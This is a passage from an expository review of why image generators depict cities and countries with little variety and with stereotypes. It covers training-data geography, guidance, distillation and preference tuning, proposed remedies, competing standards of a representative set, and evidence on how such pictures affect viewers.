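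Even a reliable difference between the images would need interpreting. The Rio prompt specified a clean, high-quality building with a favela nearby, so a derelict main building contradicts the request. The New York prompts did not specify upkeep or income, and real New York neighbourhoods differ in both, partly because of a long history of segregation and unequal investment. Comparing the generated images with photographs of many Black and white neighbourhoods would show whether, and by how much, the model exaggerates those differences.

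### Products released in 2026

No published study appears to have measured the variety of streets or cities in images from the generators that OpenAI and Google released in 2026. The newest model in both the Vienna test and the rewriting experiment is GPT Image 1.5. Tests of the 2026 products have concentrated on images of people.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and several older models for social stereotypes in photographs, storyboards and comics. With English prompts, Nano Banana 2's bias score was 17.4 percentage points higher for storyboards than for photographs, and 27.5 points higher for comics. GPT-Image-2 also generally scored higher for storyboards and comics. Switching the prompts from English to Korean raised Nano Banana 2's score for photographs by 17.4 points.

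Two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, scored close to zero in every format, largely because they followed the instructions poorly. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed to draw the scene. Similarly, some of DALL·E 2's apparent variety in Vienna came from pictures of other cities.

Format could also affect how image generators depict places. Almost every street study uses prompts for photographs, but customers also request comics, posters and illustrations. A comic panel often has to show its setting at a glance, and human artists commonly do this with a landmark or a familiar type of building. If the training pictures follow the same convention, requests for a comic set in Paris may produce the Eiffel Tower more often than requests for a photograph of a Paris street. Generating a hundred images of each kind with one version of a product, identified by date, would be enough to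 test this.

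## Why the pictures narrow, and what widens them

A model's street scenes could lack variety because its training pictures lacked it, because later tuning and sampling settings remove it, or because a short prompt leaves most of the scene open. With open models, researchers can inspect some of the training data and change one setting at a time. Most of the tests used pictures of everyday objects, so their results may not hold for streets.

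### Where captioned pictures come from

*Where Do Images Come From?* counted how often each country came up in three large collections of English captions. One of them, Re-LAION2B-en, is a cleaned version of the web data used for the early Stable Diffusion models. For 20 subjects, including houses, roads, cars and shops, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the places in each caption and matched them to countries using a place-name database. A classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the subject. In a check on 5,000 captions, 91% of the countries the system assigned were correct.

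More than half of the captions gave no location. Among those that did, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The number of pictures of a country correlated strongly with its total GDP (0.82). Houses were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28 in Re-LAION.

A country with few houses should have few pictures of them, so the team also compared the picture counts with each country's share of the world's houses and roads. For houses, 47.5% of countries had less than two thirds of the pictures their share would suggest. For roads, 23.9% did.

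*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched an earlier LAION collection for country names. English-speaking countries and the industrialised countries of Europe and East Asia had many pictures, but China had the most. Only 23% of the pictures with "China" in the caption showed a person. Many of the others may be product photographs, which would teach a model little about Chinese streets.

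These two counts measure different things. A picture captioned "a street in Juneau" counts towards the United States in the first study, but a search for country names would miss it. For a prompt like "USA", the search for names is more relevant, because a model learns a word mainly from captions that contain it. People may well write "USA" under skylines and flags but label pictures of Juneau with only the town's name. A model trained on such captions could draw the small town when asked and still draw a metropolis for the country, as Beneduce and colleagues found. Researchers could check this by sorting the LAION street pictures with "USA" in their captions into downtowns, suburbs and small towns.

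What people photograph matters as well as how many pictures they post. Norway has more pictures than Mexico in Re-LAION, but they vary less. Norway's mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges, while Mexico's include subjects such as the police and migrants. Mexico's set is more varied partly because it includes news topics, so it isn't necessarily a better guide to ordinary Mexican streets.

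### How much the data can explain

*Where Do Images Come From?* measured variety with the Vendi Score, which extends the effective number to pictures that nobody has sorted into types. The calculation compares the embeddings of every pair of pictures, divides the table of similarities by the number of pictures, and applies the entropy formula to the table's eigenvalues. For two pictures, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

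Countries with more training pictures tended to have more varied ones. The rank correlation between number and variety averaged 0.54 across the 20 subjects, with 0.60 for roads and 0.28 for houses. The study doesn't report the same correlation for generated pictures.

Other results suggest that the link with generated variety is weak. In the 16 countries that Basu and colleagues studied, the variety of generated pictures had a correlation of −0.27 with total GDP. If that figure and the 0.82 between GDP and training counts both held for the same countries, the correlation between training counts and generated variety could be at most

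(0.82 × −0.27) + √((1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.27²)) = 0.33

The estimate from 16 countries is very uncertain, so this limit is only a rough guide.

The most direct evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained only on the English LAION data. *Where Do Images Come From?* compared the model's pictures of each subject in each country with training pictures of the same subject and country. On average, the training pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the model's. The model's recall, or the share of the real range that its pictures covered, was close to zero on every continent, including those with the most training pictures.

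The model therefore lost much of the variety in its data. The figure of 2.7 may overstate how much variety of place was lost, because web pictures show houses in many contexts, while the generated ones were often close-ups. Still, adding more pictures of a country would not be enough if the model keeps so little of the variety in the pictures it already has.

### Guidance towards the prompt

One step that removes variety is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the program occasionally hides the caption, so the network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a prompt. When the model generates a picture, each step combines the two estimates:

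ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ε(z, c) and ε(z) are the estimates with and without the prompt, and w is the strength of guidance. At w = 0, the program uses ε(z, c) unchanged. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. In many programs, the "guidance scale" is 1 + w, so the 4.5 that Beneduce and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large corresponds to w = 3.5.

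In theory, guidance changes the probability of each picture x to

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c | x)^w

The first factor is how often the model would generate the picture for this prompt without guidance, and the second is how strongly the picture suggests the prompt. Real networks follow this formula only approximately.

Suppose a model without guidance would draw a country's downtowns, suburbs and villages equally often. The downtowns are the easiest to recognize as that country's, because the suburbs and villages could be in many countries.

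| Type of street | How strongly it suggests the country | Share at w = 0 | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 0.6 | 33% | 46% | 75% |
| Suburb | 0.4 | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Village | 0.3 | 33% | 23% | 7% |
| Effective number of types | | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Guidance favours scenes that identify a place over scenes that are merely common there. It makes ordinary suburbs appear less often, even if most of the population lives in them. This is close to the definition of a stereotype, and it may partly explain why generators put lanterns on so many Beijing streets.

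Ho and Salimans showed the same effect with three overlapping clouds of points, one per class. As guidance increased, the points of each class moved away from the other classes and concentrated in a smaller area.

Tests on real models show the same effect. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered both recall and the Vendi Score. Choosing starting noise that leads to more varied pictures is a partial remedy. In the same study, it raised variety at every guidance setting tested, but that test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects and animals, not places.

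### The trade-off between variety, realism and fidelity

Developers use guidance because it makes pictures look better and follow the prompt more closely. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, measured what developers give up by using it. They ran several versions of Stable Diffusion at many settings and looked for the best combinations of qualities, where improving one makes another worse.

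Raising the guidance scale from 1.01 to 3 brought the largest gains in fidelity to the prompt. Above 7.5, most models stopped becoming more realistic. Variety generally fell as guidance increased, so a very high setting reduces variety with little or no gain in realism.

The team then varied only the guidance scale for prompts such as "car in Africa", with 27 objects in six regions and 180 pictures per prompt. In every region, more varied pictures were less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. The best combinations of realism and variety were visibly worse for Africa and West Asia than elsewhere, and the differences between regions grew as realism increased. Tuning a model for realism could therefore make pictures of some regions more stereotyped than pictures of others. The fidelity score checked only whether the object appeared, so a car on an implausible street still counted as correct.

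Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the test, produced some of the best combinations of variety and fidelity in every region. Stable Diffusion XL narrowed the gap in both between Africa and the richer regions, but its faster version, SDXL-Turbo, lost much of that improvement.

### Distillation into a few steps

SDXL-Turbo was made by distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slower "teacher". In the main test by Astolfi and colleagues, its pictures were about as realistic as those of Stable Diffusion XL but much less varied. They attribute the loss of variety to the adversarial part of the training, which rewards the student for pictures that a second network can't distinguish from the target pictures. A student can do this with a small range of convincing pictures.

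FLUX.1-schnell, one of the two models in the American study, is also distilled. It produced dense city streets for "USA" in four steps with the guidance setting at zero, so guidance during generation can't be the whole cause of the narrowing.

But guidance may still have affected FLUX.1-schnell during distillation. Beneduce and colleagues report that its developers used latent adversarial diffusion distillation. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) describes this method for another model, SD3-Turbo. A teacher model generates the student model's training pictures, with guidance at a constant strength. The researchers chose generated pictures over real ones because the generated ones match their captions more closely. If FLUX.1-schnell was trained the same way, it learned from pictures that guidance had already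 narrowed, and setting guidance to zero afterwards would not undo that.

*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) reports that student models inherit their teacher's guidance. When the researchers applied guidance again during distillation, variety fell severely on ImageNet. They recommend leaving out this extra guidance for such data and adding a training term that rewards the student for turning different noise into different pictures.

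Distilled image models seem to lose much of their variety in the first step of generation. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) found that these models often turn different starting noise into similar pictures. Most of the variety returned when the teacher model handled the first part of the process and the distilled student did the remaining three steps. The researchers then trained a small add-on that makes the student's first step more like the teacher's. In a four-step version of FLUX.1-dev, the add-on raised variety, measured with DINO embeddings, by 48.3%, while picture quality remained competitive.

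*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already proposed a similar method, which uses the original model for the first step or steps and the distilled model for the rest. It needs no further training, but both models have to be available. The early steps largely determine a picture's overall structure, which for a street probably includes the width of the road and whether towers or low houses stand beside it.

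Both remedies increase variety, but they are designed to restore the variety of the teacher model, so they can't be expected to correct its stereotypes. Distillation also can't be the whole cause, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large took 28 steps in the American study and still generated a metropolis for "USA".

### Tuning on what people prefer

Many developers also adjust a finished model to produce pictures people like. Astolfi and colleagues argue that this neglects variety, because a model can meet the target with a single attractive picture that fits the prompt. The argument is sound, but they didn't test it by comparing a model before and after this tuning.

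Rating pictures one at a time can favour a narrow range of pictures, and raters' taste could narrow it further. If raters usually prefer a well-kept downtown to an equally realistic street of worn houses, a model that learns from their choices will draw more downtowns.

Basu and colleagues interpret FLUX.1-dev's spotless but uniform pictures as a possible trade-off between polish and variety, which fits this explanation. But the four models they compared also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show that preference tuning caused the uniformity.

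Filtering finished pictures has a similar effect. Astolfi and colleagues generated several pictures per prompt and kept those that CLIP scored as the best match. Realism and fidelity rose and variety fell, though less than with stronger guidance. Preference tuning could work like a permanent version of this filter, based on people's taste instead of CLIP's score.

Researchers could test the effect on streets by generating a few hundred pictures for a country with one model before and after preference tuning, keeping the starting noise and settings the same. If the tuned version's pictures showed fewer suburbs and villages, tuning would be the cause.

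### Open prompts and more specific ones

A prompt such as "a street in the USA" leaves nearly everything open, so the image reveals the model's default scene. The prompt's openness doesn't explain why that scene is a downtown, because a model that showed street types in their real proportions would produce varied images from the same prompt. Users can avoid the default by specifying the scene themselves, and how they specify it affects the result.

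Making a prompt more specific and then repeating it usually doesn't add much variety. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, note that earlier work found only minimal gains from more detailed place names. In Tan's test, street and neighbourhood names made pictures only slightly more like photographs of the right street. The main benefit of a more specific prompt is that the picture may be easier to recognise as the named place.

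Naming a different place in each prompt should work much better. For American streets, a user could pick towns at random, weighted by population. Both models in the American study produced different scenes for different states, so varying the town would add variety to the combined set.

This method also changes the average, because the user decides how often each kind of place appears. It shouldn't make individual pictures less realistic, but some place names would need clarifying so that the model doesn't, for example, draw Pierre as a French town. Beneduce and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts as a remedy but did not test them.

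Users can name underused features in the same way. If 40% of a country's streets are unpaved, 40% of the prompts could ask for an unpaved road. This corrects the average for that feature and adds variety, but other features may remain just as uniform. Users should also check the pictures, because the test by Teotia and colleagues showed that a model may fail to draw a feature it was asked for.

Rewording the prompt without changing its content is less reliable. Askari Hemmat and colleagues had a language model paraphrase prompts of the form "object in region". Measured against the GeoDE photographs, recall rose from 0.337 to 0.449, but precision, which measures realism, fell from 0.413 to 0.338. Measured against Dollar Street, recall fell slightly, from 0.472 to 0.465. The language model was given a description of each photo collection, including GeoDE's rules about lighting and framing,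 so part of the recall gain on GeoDE may come from imitating its style.

### Steering each picture away from the last

The main proposal by Askari Hemmat and colleagues, contextualised Vendi Score guidance, changes how the model generates pictures instead of the prompt. The program keeps the pictures it has already made for a prompt. While it makes the next one, it regularly estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts the process in two ways:

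adjustment = α ∇VS(x̂, earlier pictures) − β ∇VS(x̂, real photographs)

Here x̂ is the estimated picture, VS is the Vendi Score of that picture together with the others, and ∇ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. The first term pushes the new picture away from the earlier ones. The second has a minus sign, so it pulls the picture towards a few real photographs. α and β set the strength of each term. In the main test, the program used two photographs per object and adjusted the picture every five steps.

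The table compares the methods on 27 objects in six regions, using GeoDE photographs as the standard. The last two columns show the average match between picture and prompt, as measured by CLIP, and the time per picture on one graphics processor.

| Method | Recall (variety) | Precision (realism) | Match with prompt | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.337 | 0.413 | 0.242 | 2.5 |
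| Away from earlier pictures only | 0.470 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 6.6 |
| Towards real photographs only | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.261 | not reported |
| Both | 0.493 | 0.424 | 0.254 | 6.7 |

Pushing pictures apart without reference to photographs increased variety but made the pictures less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Some had odd shapes and colours or turned black and white. When the method also used photographs as a reference, it scored better than the original model on all three measures. The trade-off that Astolfi and colleagues found can therefore be avoided, at least when a model has extra information.

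The photographs alone produced about 80% of the gain in recall, and it hardly mattered where they came from. Photographs from the region in the prompt gave results within 1–2% of those from random regions on every measure except recall in the worst-performing region, where they were 5% better. The photographs therefore seem to supply mainly the general look of GeoDE and fairly little information about a particular region.

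GeoDE's rules require the object to fill at least a quarter of the picture, and the researchers noticed that objects often became larger and more central with their method. A larger object leaves less room for a stereotyped background, so the score may improve without the model's streets becoming more varied.

The gain also depends on the photographs used for scoring. Against Dollar Street photographs, recall rose only from 0.472 to 0.511, while precision rose from 0.428 to 0.486. In a small survey of people in five countries, raters chose the adjusted sets 1.44 times as often as the original model's sets when judging which was closer to real photographs in variety. If every answer favoured one or the other, they chose the adjusted sets 59% of the time.

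The method takes 2.7 times as long per picture, and the pictures have to be made in sequence because each depends on the earlier ones. The first term doesn't help someone who requests a single picture, unless the service keeps a record of what it generated for other users. The second term can still move a single picture towards the real photographs, so the choice of photographs affects the average as well as the variety.

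Semantic guidance, another method in the same test, pushed pictures away from the region's name. For "car in Africa", it made the car less like what the model associates with Africa. Recall rose to 0.391 and precision to 0.459, the highest precision of any method against GeoDE. It takes only 3.2 seconds per picture, but the user has to know in advance that the model exaggerates the region. For a street, where the region is most of what the user is asking for, this method could also remove accurate local features.

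### Coordinates, street layouts and retrieval

Place names are imprecise, so *GPS as a Control Signal for Image Generation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a model latitude and longitude as numbers. The researchers adapted Stable Diffusion 1.4 using about 502,000 geotagged Flickr photographs of Manhattan and 315,000 of Paris. A small network converts the coordinates into a form the image model can use alongside the prompt. The models in Tan's test received coordinates only as ordinary text.

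The team measured how well 1,292 pictures matched their prompts and coordinates. They scored the match with coordinates using a separate model trained to link photographs with coordinates.

| Method | Match with prompt | Match with location |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompt only | 29.13 | 1.21 |
| Original model, prompt and street address | 26.65 | 4.25 |
| Adapted model, prompt and coordinates | 27.88 | 8.15 |
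| Nearest real photograph | 18.77 | 13.66 |

Coordinates made the pictures much more specific to their location but slightly less faithful to the prompt. Part of the improvement over the original model comes from the extra training on local photographs. But the version trained with coordinates still matched locations much better than one given the same training with addresses.

These scores measure recognition, and the study did not test variety. A user could probably get a varied set by choosing coordinates at random across a city. But Feng and colleagues trained the model on tourists' photographs, so even a random point may produce what visitors photograph there. When they trained models on only a few thousand pictures of one landmark, the models sometimes lost variety, and the team had to add a training term to preserve what the original model had learned.

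Another approach starts from the layout of a real street. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing streetscapes from street-view imagery using diffusion models*, collected panoramas every 500 metres in Chicago and Orlando and cut them into 32,000 pictures. For each picture, they gave the model a mask showing the shape of the road and a text description with the city and the percentage of the scene taken up by buildings, trees, sky and other features.

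Adding the road mask improved the overlap between the generated layout and the real one by 46.4% in Chicago and 23.7% in Orlando. Overall realism stayed about the same. When the text and the mask conflicted, the mask had more influence.

This test measures control, not variety. The original model's layouts were, if anything, too random for the planners' purpose. But the method could correct the average layout if the masks came from a fair sample of a city's streets, because every picture would then follow a real street. The regular 500-metre spacing helps because it includes streets that few people would choose to photograph, but it gives every stretch of road equal weight, however many people live there. The mask also fixes only the road, so the houses beside it could all look alike.

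Retrieval is a looser version of the same idea. The program searches a database for pictures related to the request and gives them to the model as extra guidance. Astolfi and colleagues tested an early retrieval model on a general collection of photographs. Increasing the number of retrieved pictures from 4 to 20 raised variety slightly without reducing fidelity.

One old model is weak evidence against retrieval as a whole. For streets, the results would depend largely on how the program searches. If it retrieves the pictures that CLIP scores as the best match for "Paris", it will tend to find pictures of the famous districts. Choosing at random from an evenly spread collection of Paris photographs would probably give more variety.

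### More balanced training data

Better data is the most obvious remedy for uneven data, but it has the least direct evidence behind it. *Where Do Images Come From?* did not retrain a model, and Astolfi and colleagues note that the effect of data is hard to study because most developers don't publish how they filter their data.

Adding captions in more languages would change which countries appear in the training data. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America accounts for 26.4% of the places, compared with 1.8% in the English ones. If a fifth of the captions with a location were Spanish and the rest English, South America's share would be about 6.7% (0.2 × 26.4 + 0.8 × 1.8). A model trained on this mix would probably draw South American streets more often for prompts that don't include a country.

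Balancing the number of training pictures from each country would not necessarily increase the variety within each one. A thousand more pictures of Norwegian fjords would raise Norway's count without adding any pictures of its towns. Developers would also need pictures of ordinary places, with captions that name the country as well as the town. Even then, guidance and distillation could remove much of the added variety.

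A fairly small experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could train two copies of an open model on equal numbers of American street pictures. One would train on web pictures with "USA" in their captions, and the other on pictures from random addresses across the country, with "USA" added to every caption. Both would then generate "a street in the USA" with and without guidance. If the second copy generated many more suburbs and small towns even with guidance, better data would be an effective fix. If both copies generated mostly downtowns once guidance was on, developers would have to change the sampling as well.

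## What a fair set of pictures would show, and who is harmed by a narrow one

Developers who want a model's street scenes to be more varied must decide what a fair set would show, because a prompt such as "a street in the USA" doesn't specify this. A fair set could match where people live, cover every kind of place equally, show scenes that residents recognise, or show the typical scene that most users want. People could call any of these "representative". Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's different meanings, including a typical case, a proportional match and inclusive coverage, and warn that the choice between them has practical and moral consequences.

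### One hundred American streets

The 2020 census shows how far two of these standards differ. The U.S. Census Bureau divides the country into four regions and classes each area as urban or rural. The table divides 100 pictures among the eight combinations of region and setting, first by population and then equally.

| Kind of place | By population | By equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast, urban | 15 | 12 or 13 |
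| Northeast, rural | 3 | 12 or 13 |
| Midwest, urban | 15 | 12 or 13 |
| Midwest, rural | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| South, urban | 29 | 12 or 13 |
| South, rural | 9 | 12 or 13 |
| West, urban | 21 | 12 or 13 |
| West, rural | 3 | 12 or 13 |
| All urban | 80 | 50 |
| All rural | 20 | 50 |

Replacing about 30 pictures would turn one set into the other. The effective number of types is 6.3 for the first set and 8 for the second, so both are varied. A set of only big-city downtowns fails both standards, so developers can start to correct it before they decide which standard is right.

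The case for proportional sets is that people who draw conclusions from them will be roughly correct. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer made a similar case in 1895, when he proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everyone. A set of street scenes could be proportional to land area or to population. Urban areas cover about 3% of American land, so a set based on land area would have about 97 rural pictures in every 100. Population seems the better basis, since most people who ask what American streets look like probably want to see the kinds of places where Americans live.

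A set that matches the census on region and setting can still misrepresent wealth or the age of buildings. Adding five income levels and four building ages to the table would create 160 combinations, more than the number of pictures. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match a population on every variable at once. Choosing addresses at random gets every feature about right on average, but small sets will often be unrepresentative. Four pictures chosen this way would include no rural street 41% of the time.

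Equal coverage includes places that a proportional set would nearly or entirely leave out. Basu and colleagues considered whether the ideal set for GeoDiv should look affluent and well kept or show the full range of conditions, and chose the full range to promote inclusivity. Such a set suits a user who needs to see what exists, such as a film-maker looking for locations.

However, the result depends heavily on which types are listed. In the US government's 2017 American Housing Survey, 52% of households described their neighbourhood as suburban, 27% as urban and 21% as rural. Equal coverage of those three types would give 33 rural pictures of the same country instead of 50.

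If all five of GeoDiv's affluence levels were equally common in each country's pictures, every country's average would be 3. Japan and Nigeria would look equally rich, and a fifth of the pictures of each would show luxury.

Requiring only that each relevant group appear at least once avoids most of this. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) describes this as a strong version of coverage, and it doesn't require the proportions to match. A developer could guarantee that minimum and divide the remaining pictures by population. With 100 pictures, the proportional set above already meets the minimum, but in a set of ten the minimum would take up eight.

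### Residents and users as judges

Residents can spot errors that census data would not reveal, such as the wrong building stone. But when the pictures are of a whole country, a resident of Miami may not recognise a street in Montana, and residents of the same city also disagree with each other.

In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) describes working with 30 community organisations in Montréal to collect 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, then tuning Stable Diffusion XL on those choices. Residents made 2,100 judgments comparing the tuned model with the original. Tuning helped where they had a preference, with 700 judgments favouring the tuned model and 300 the original, but the other 1,100, more than half, were neutral.

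The Montréal comparisons were about what makes a public space inclusive. Residents may agree more about whether a picture looks like their city. Mushkani's work with photographs of real streets suggests this, since people agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about inclusivity. Group discussion brought their views closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed. A sensible version of the residents' standard would therefore require each group of residents to recognise some of the pictures, instead of averaging everyone's ratings.

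The best evidence about what users want comes from pictures of people. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 Americans to estimate the gender mix of a social category, such as how many of ten firefighters are men. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to all women, and judged which mix was appropriate. The answers were close to the participants' own estimates and clearly different from an even split in all six categories. Asking for estimates first may have influenced the later answers, although the researchers added unrelated questions to reduce this. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues similarly found that most people wanted pictures of occupations to show either the real proportions or a more even balance,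 and fewer than 5% wanted the stereotype reversed.

If these results carry over to streets, users who ask for many pictures want something close to the proportional standard, based on the proportions they imagine. Meeting that preference works fairly well when users know the country. But when they know it only from films and news, the proportions they imagine may be the stereotype, and a model tuned to satisfy them would reproduce it.

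### The defence of typical pictures

One defence of the typical scene comes from prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people regard some members of a category as better examples than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Liu and colleagues use this theory to interpret their Vienna results. Someone who wants one picture of Vienna for a greetings card will probably be happy with the cathedral. A plain residential street would not suit the card, because it could be in Graz or Munich.

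Ordinary streets may be easier to recognise than this defence implies. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually recognised the country in the street-view test by Huang and colleagues. People may do worse, but signs, road markings and building styles evidently reveal a lot about where a street is. Tan found that image models often get such details wrong, so a landmark may be their easiest way to make a place recognisable. The defence will weaken as models learn to draw the details correctly.

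The defence also confuses what is typical with what is distinctive. A robin is a good example of a bird because it shares most of its features with other birds. St. Stephen's Cathedral is an excellent example of a Viennese landmark but a poor example of a Viennese building, because it looks like almost nothing else in the city. If 3% of a city's streets have a view of its famous tower, and no other city has such a tower, a picture with the tower identifies the city with certainty but is unlike the other 97% of its streets.

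Prototype theory supports variety when a user asks for many pictures. People asked to name ten birds include less typical ones along with robins, because those also belong to the category. A typical scene is therefore easiest to defend as the first picture in a set. But if a service gives a million users the same typical scene first, it puts a million similar pictures into circulation, even though each user's request was reasonable.

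The defence is weakest for users who don't know the place. Someone who has no idea what Vienna looks like can't recognise it from a picture, so they learn about the city from the picture instead. They would learn very little about where the Viennese live from twenty pictures of cathedrals.

### Imaginative geographies

Geographers have another explanation for why some places are shown through symbols and others in ordinary detail. In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said used the term "imaginative geographies" for the mental boundaries people draw between a familiar space that is "ours" and an unfamiliar one that is "theirs". The boundary can be entirely arbitrary, and the people on the far side don't have to accept it or even know about it. Those who drew it still come to see the others' land and character as different from their own.

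*Virtual Imaginative Geographies* applies this idea to landscapes generated by Midjourney. It draws on later work by the geographer Simandan, who argues that people picture distant places more abstractly, keeping a few main features and dropping incidental ones. Prompts with the word "Mediterranean" produced olive groves, and prompts with "Patagonia" produced the Andes and guanacos, a relative of the llama, even when they didn't mention these features. Cattle in images of subtropical Africa were thin despite standing on lush grass, which the researchers link to the association of Africa with famine.

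They also cite a study by Alkhateeb and colleagues in which people displaced by the Syrian war described the landscapes of their former homes. Image models given these descriptions often produced pictures of what Western viewers expect an Arab country to look like. This is stronger evidence of stereotyping than a picture made from a country's name alone, because the models had descriptions from people who knew the places.

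Said's idea helps explain what the stereotypes contain, such as which countries look poor or old-fashioned, but it explains the overall loss of variety less well. In GeoDiv, pictures of richer countries were, if anything, slightly less varied than pictures of poorer ones. If distance from Western image-makers were the main cause, pictures of Western countries should be clearly more varied. Guidance and distillation narrow the pictures of every country, while the training data influences which scene remains.

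Researchers could test this account by asking residents and visitors to photograph and caption the same city, then training one copy of a model on each collection. If Said's distinction matters, the copy trained on the visitors' collection should generate scenes with more symbols and fewer incidental details.

### Where people use generated places

Ye warned after the Wenxin Yige experiment that using such pictures in teaching could strengthen students' stereotypes of other countries, but didn't test this in a classroom. The concern is reasonable because students often know too little about the places they study to correct what they see.

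Tourists are in a similar position. Finland's tourist board has used generative AI in a campaign. In *Tourism destination stereotypes and generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) generated images*, Zhu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that generated pictures of ten destinations were highly alike and missed much of the places' diversity. It remains to be shown that such pictures change travellers' choices. If they do, businesses away from the famous sights are likely to lose out.

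The best-documented uses of generated street images are in urban planning. Liu and colleagues describe Vienna as adopting them for public participation, citing a 2025 blog post by DIALOGPLUS. *Zukunftsbilder in der Raumplanung*, a TU Wien thesis by Bierkle and Reisenbichler (2025), tested generated pictures of redesigned Viennese streets with an A/B test, an online survey and three case studies. People could find the pictures as attractive as conventional renderings, and mostly discussed the redesigns shown. The pictures were most useful early in planning and less suitable for technical detail. Planners in Helsinki used an image platform in two workshops in January 2023, one with 15 residents and one with local business owners, according to Apolitical's *Helsinki Summer Streets*.

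These uses carry a different risk from a prompt like "Vienna". The participants are discussing streets they know, so a model that tends to show the cathedral may do little harm. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) describes workshops in which participants noticed elements that nobody had proposed, questioned the relative sizes of roads and pavements, and sometimes rejected the pictures. A facilitator helped them separate the model's additions from their own ideas.

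*WeDesign* (2025), a study of bilingual consultations using Stable Diffusion XL, found that pictures made on the spot could stimulate ideas and help people communicate, but did not adequately represent the needs of marginalised groups. If a model can't draw what someone asks for, that person's proposal may get less attention than one the model draws well.

News illustrations could spread a narrow view of a country to readers who have never been there. None of the street studies measured how often newsrooms use generated scenes or what readers conclude from them. *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes a related experiment, led by Guy Grinfeld at Tel Aviv University, in which people were more likely to think a picture was real if they had seen it before, even when it was generated. The researchers repeated the same picture, so the result may not apply to many similar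 pictures of one country. People can also believe that a picture is real without believing that it is typical.

Developers already train some models on generated pictures, as Sauer and colleagues did with SD3-Turbo. Suppose half the real photographs captioned with a country's name show downtowns, and a model trained on them draws downtowns 80% of the time, which multiplies the odds of a downtown by four. If each new model trains only on the previous one's pictures and multiplies the odds by four again, the share rises to 94% and then 98%. If 70% of each new training set is real photographs, the share levels off at about 86%. In this example, training on generated pictures makes the narrowing worse, but including real photographs each time limits it.

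A narrow set of pictures can do harm even if it changes no one's beliefs. In the 27-country survey, people in Japan mostly had to name their country to get pictures they recognised, so the product works less well for them by default.

### Do the pictures change what people believe?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether stereotyped street scenes change viewers' beliefs about a place. The closest experiments measured support for a policy, or bias about groups of people.

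Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, showed Americans real streets and asked about an imaginary bill to improve public transport, pavements and cycle lanes. One group read a description of each redesigned street, another saw simple cartoon illustrations, and a third saw realistic pictures made with DALL·E 2. Participants did not know that AI had made the pictures. Average support was 5.4 out of 10 with the descriptions, 6.0 with the cartoons and 6.4 with the realistic pictures, so simple illustrations produced more than half of the gain. A second study with different pictures confirmed the main result, and the two studies had 3,129 participants in total. The results suggest that generated streets can influence opinions about what a city should become, but they don't show whether such pictures also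 influence beliefs about what a city is like now.

Sim and colleagues tested beliefs more directly, in three studies with 1,881 people. Participants used what looked like an image generator, which showed four pictures for each of 12 occupations. They then took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people connect two ideas, in this case men and brilliance. Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen this association compared with pictures of neutral objects, but pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened it.

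The bias was strong at the start, so a few dozen more stereotyped pictures may have added little. People often have much weaker ideas about a distant country's streets, so the same number of pictures could change their beliefs more. Other evidence about people is less reassuring. Sim and colleagues cite experiments in which stereotyped image-search results affected hiring decisions, and in another experiment, generated faces that lacked diversity increased racial and gender bias.

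Stereotyped pictures can also affect what people choose to publish. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2025), Gao, Xia and Zhong ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped. Making people aware of the stereotypes did not by itself stop them from choosing stereotyped pictures that seemed harmless. A teacher or editor choosing from four similar street scenes may also pick a stereotyped one, and a warning label might not help much.

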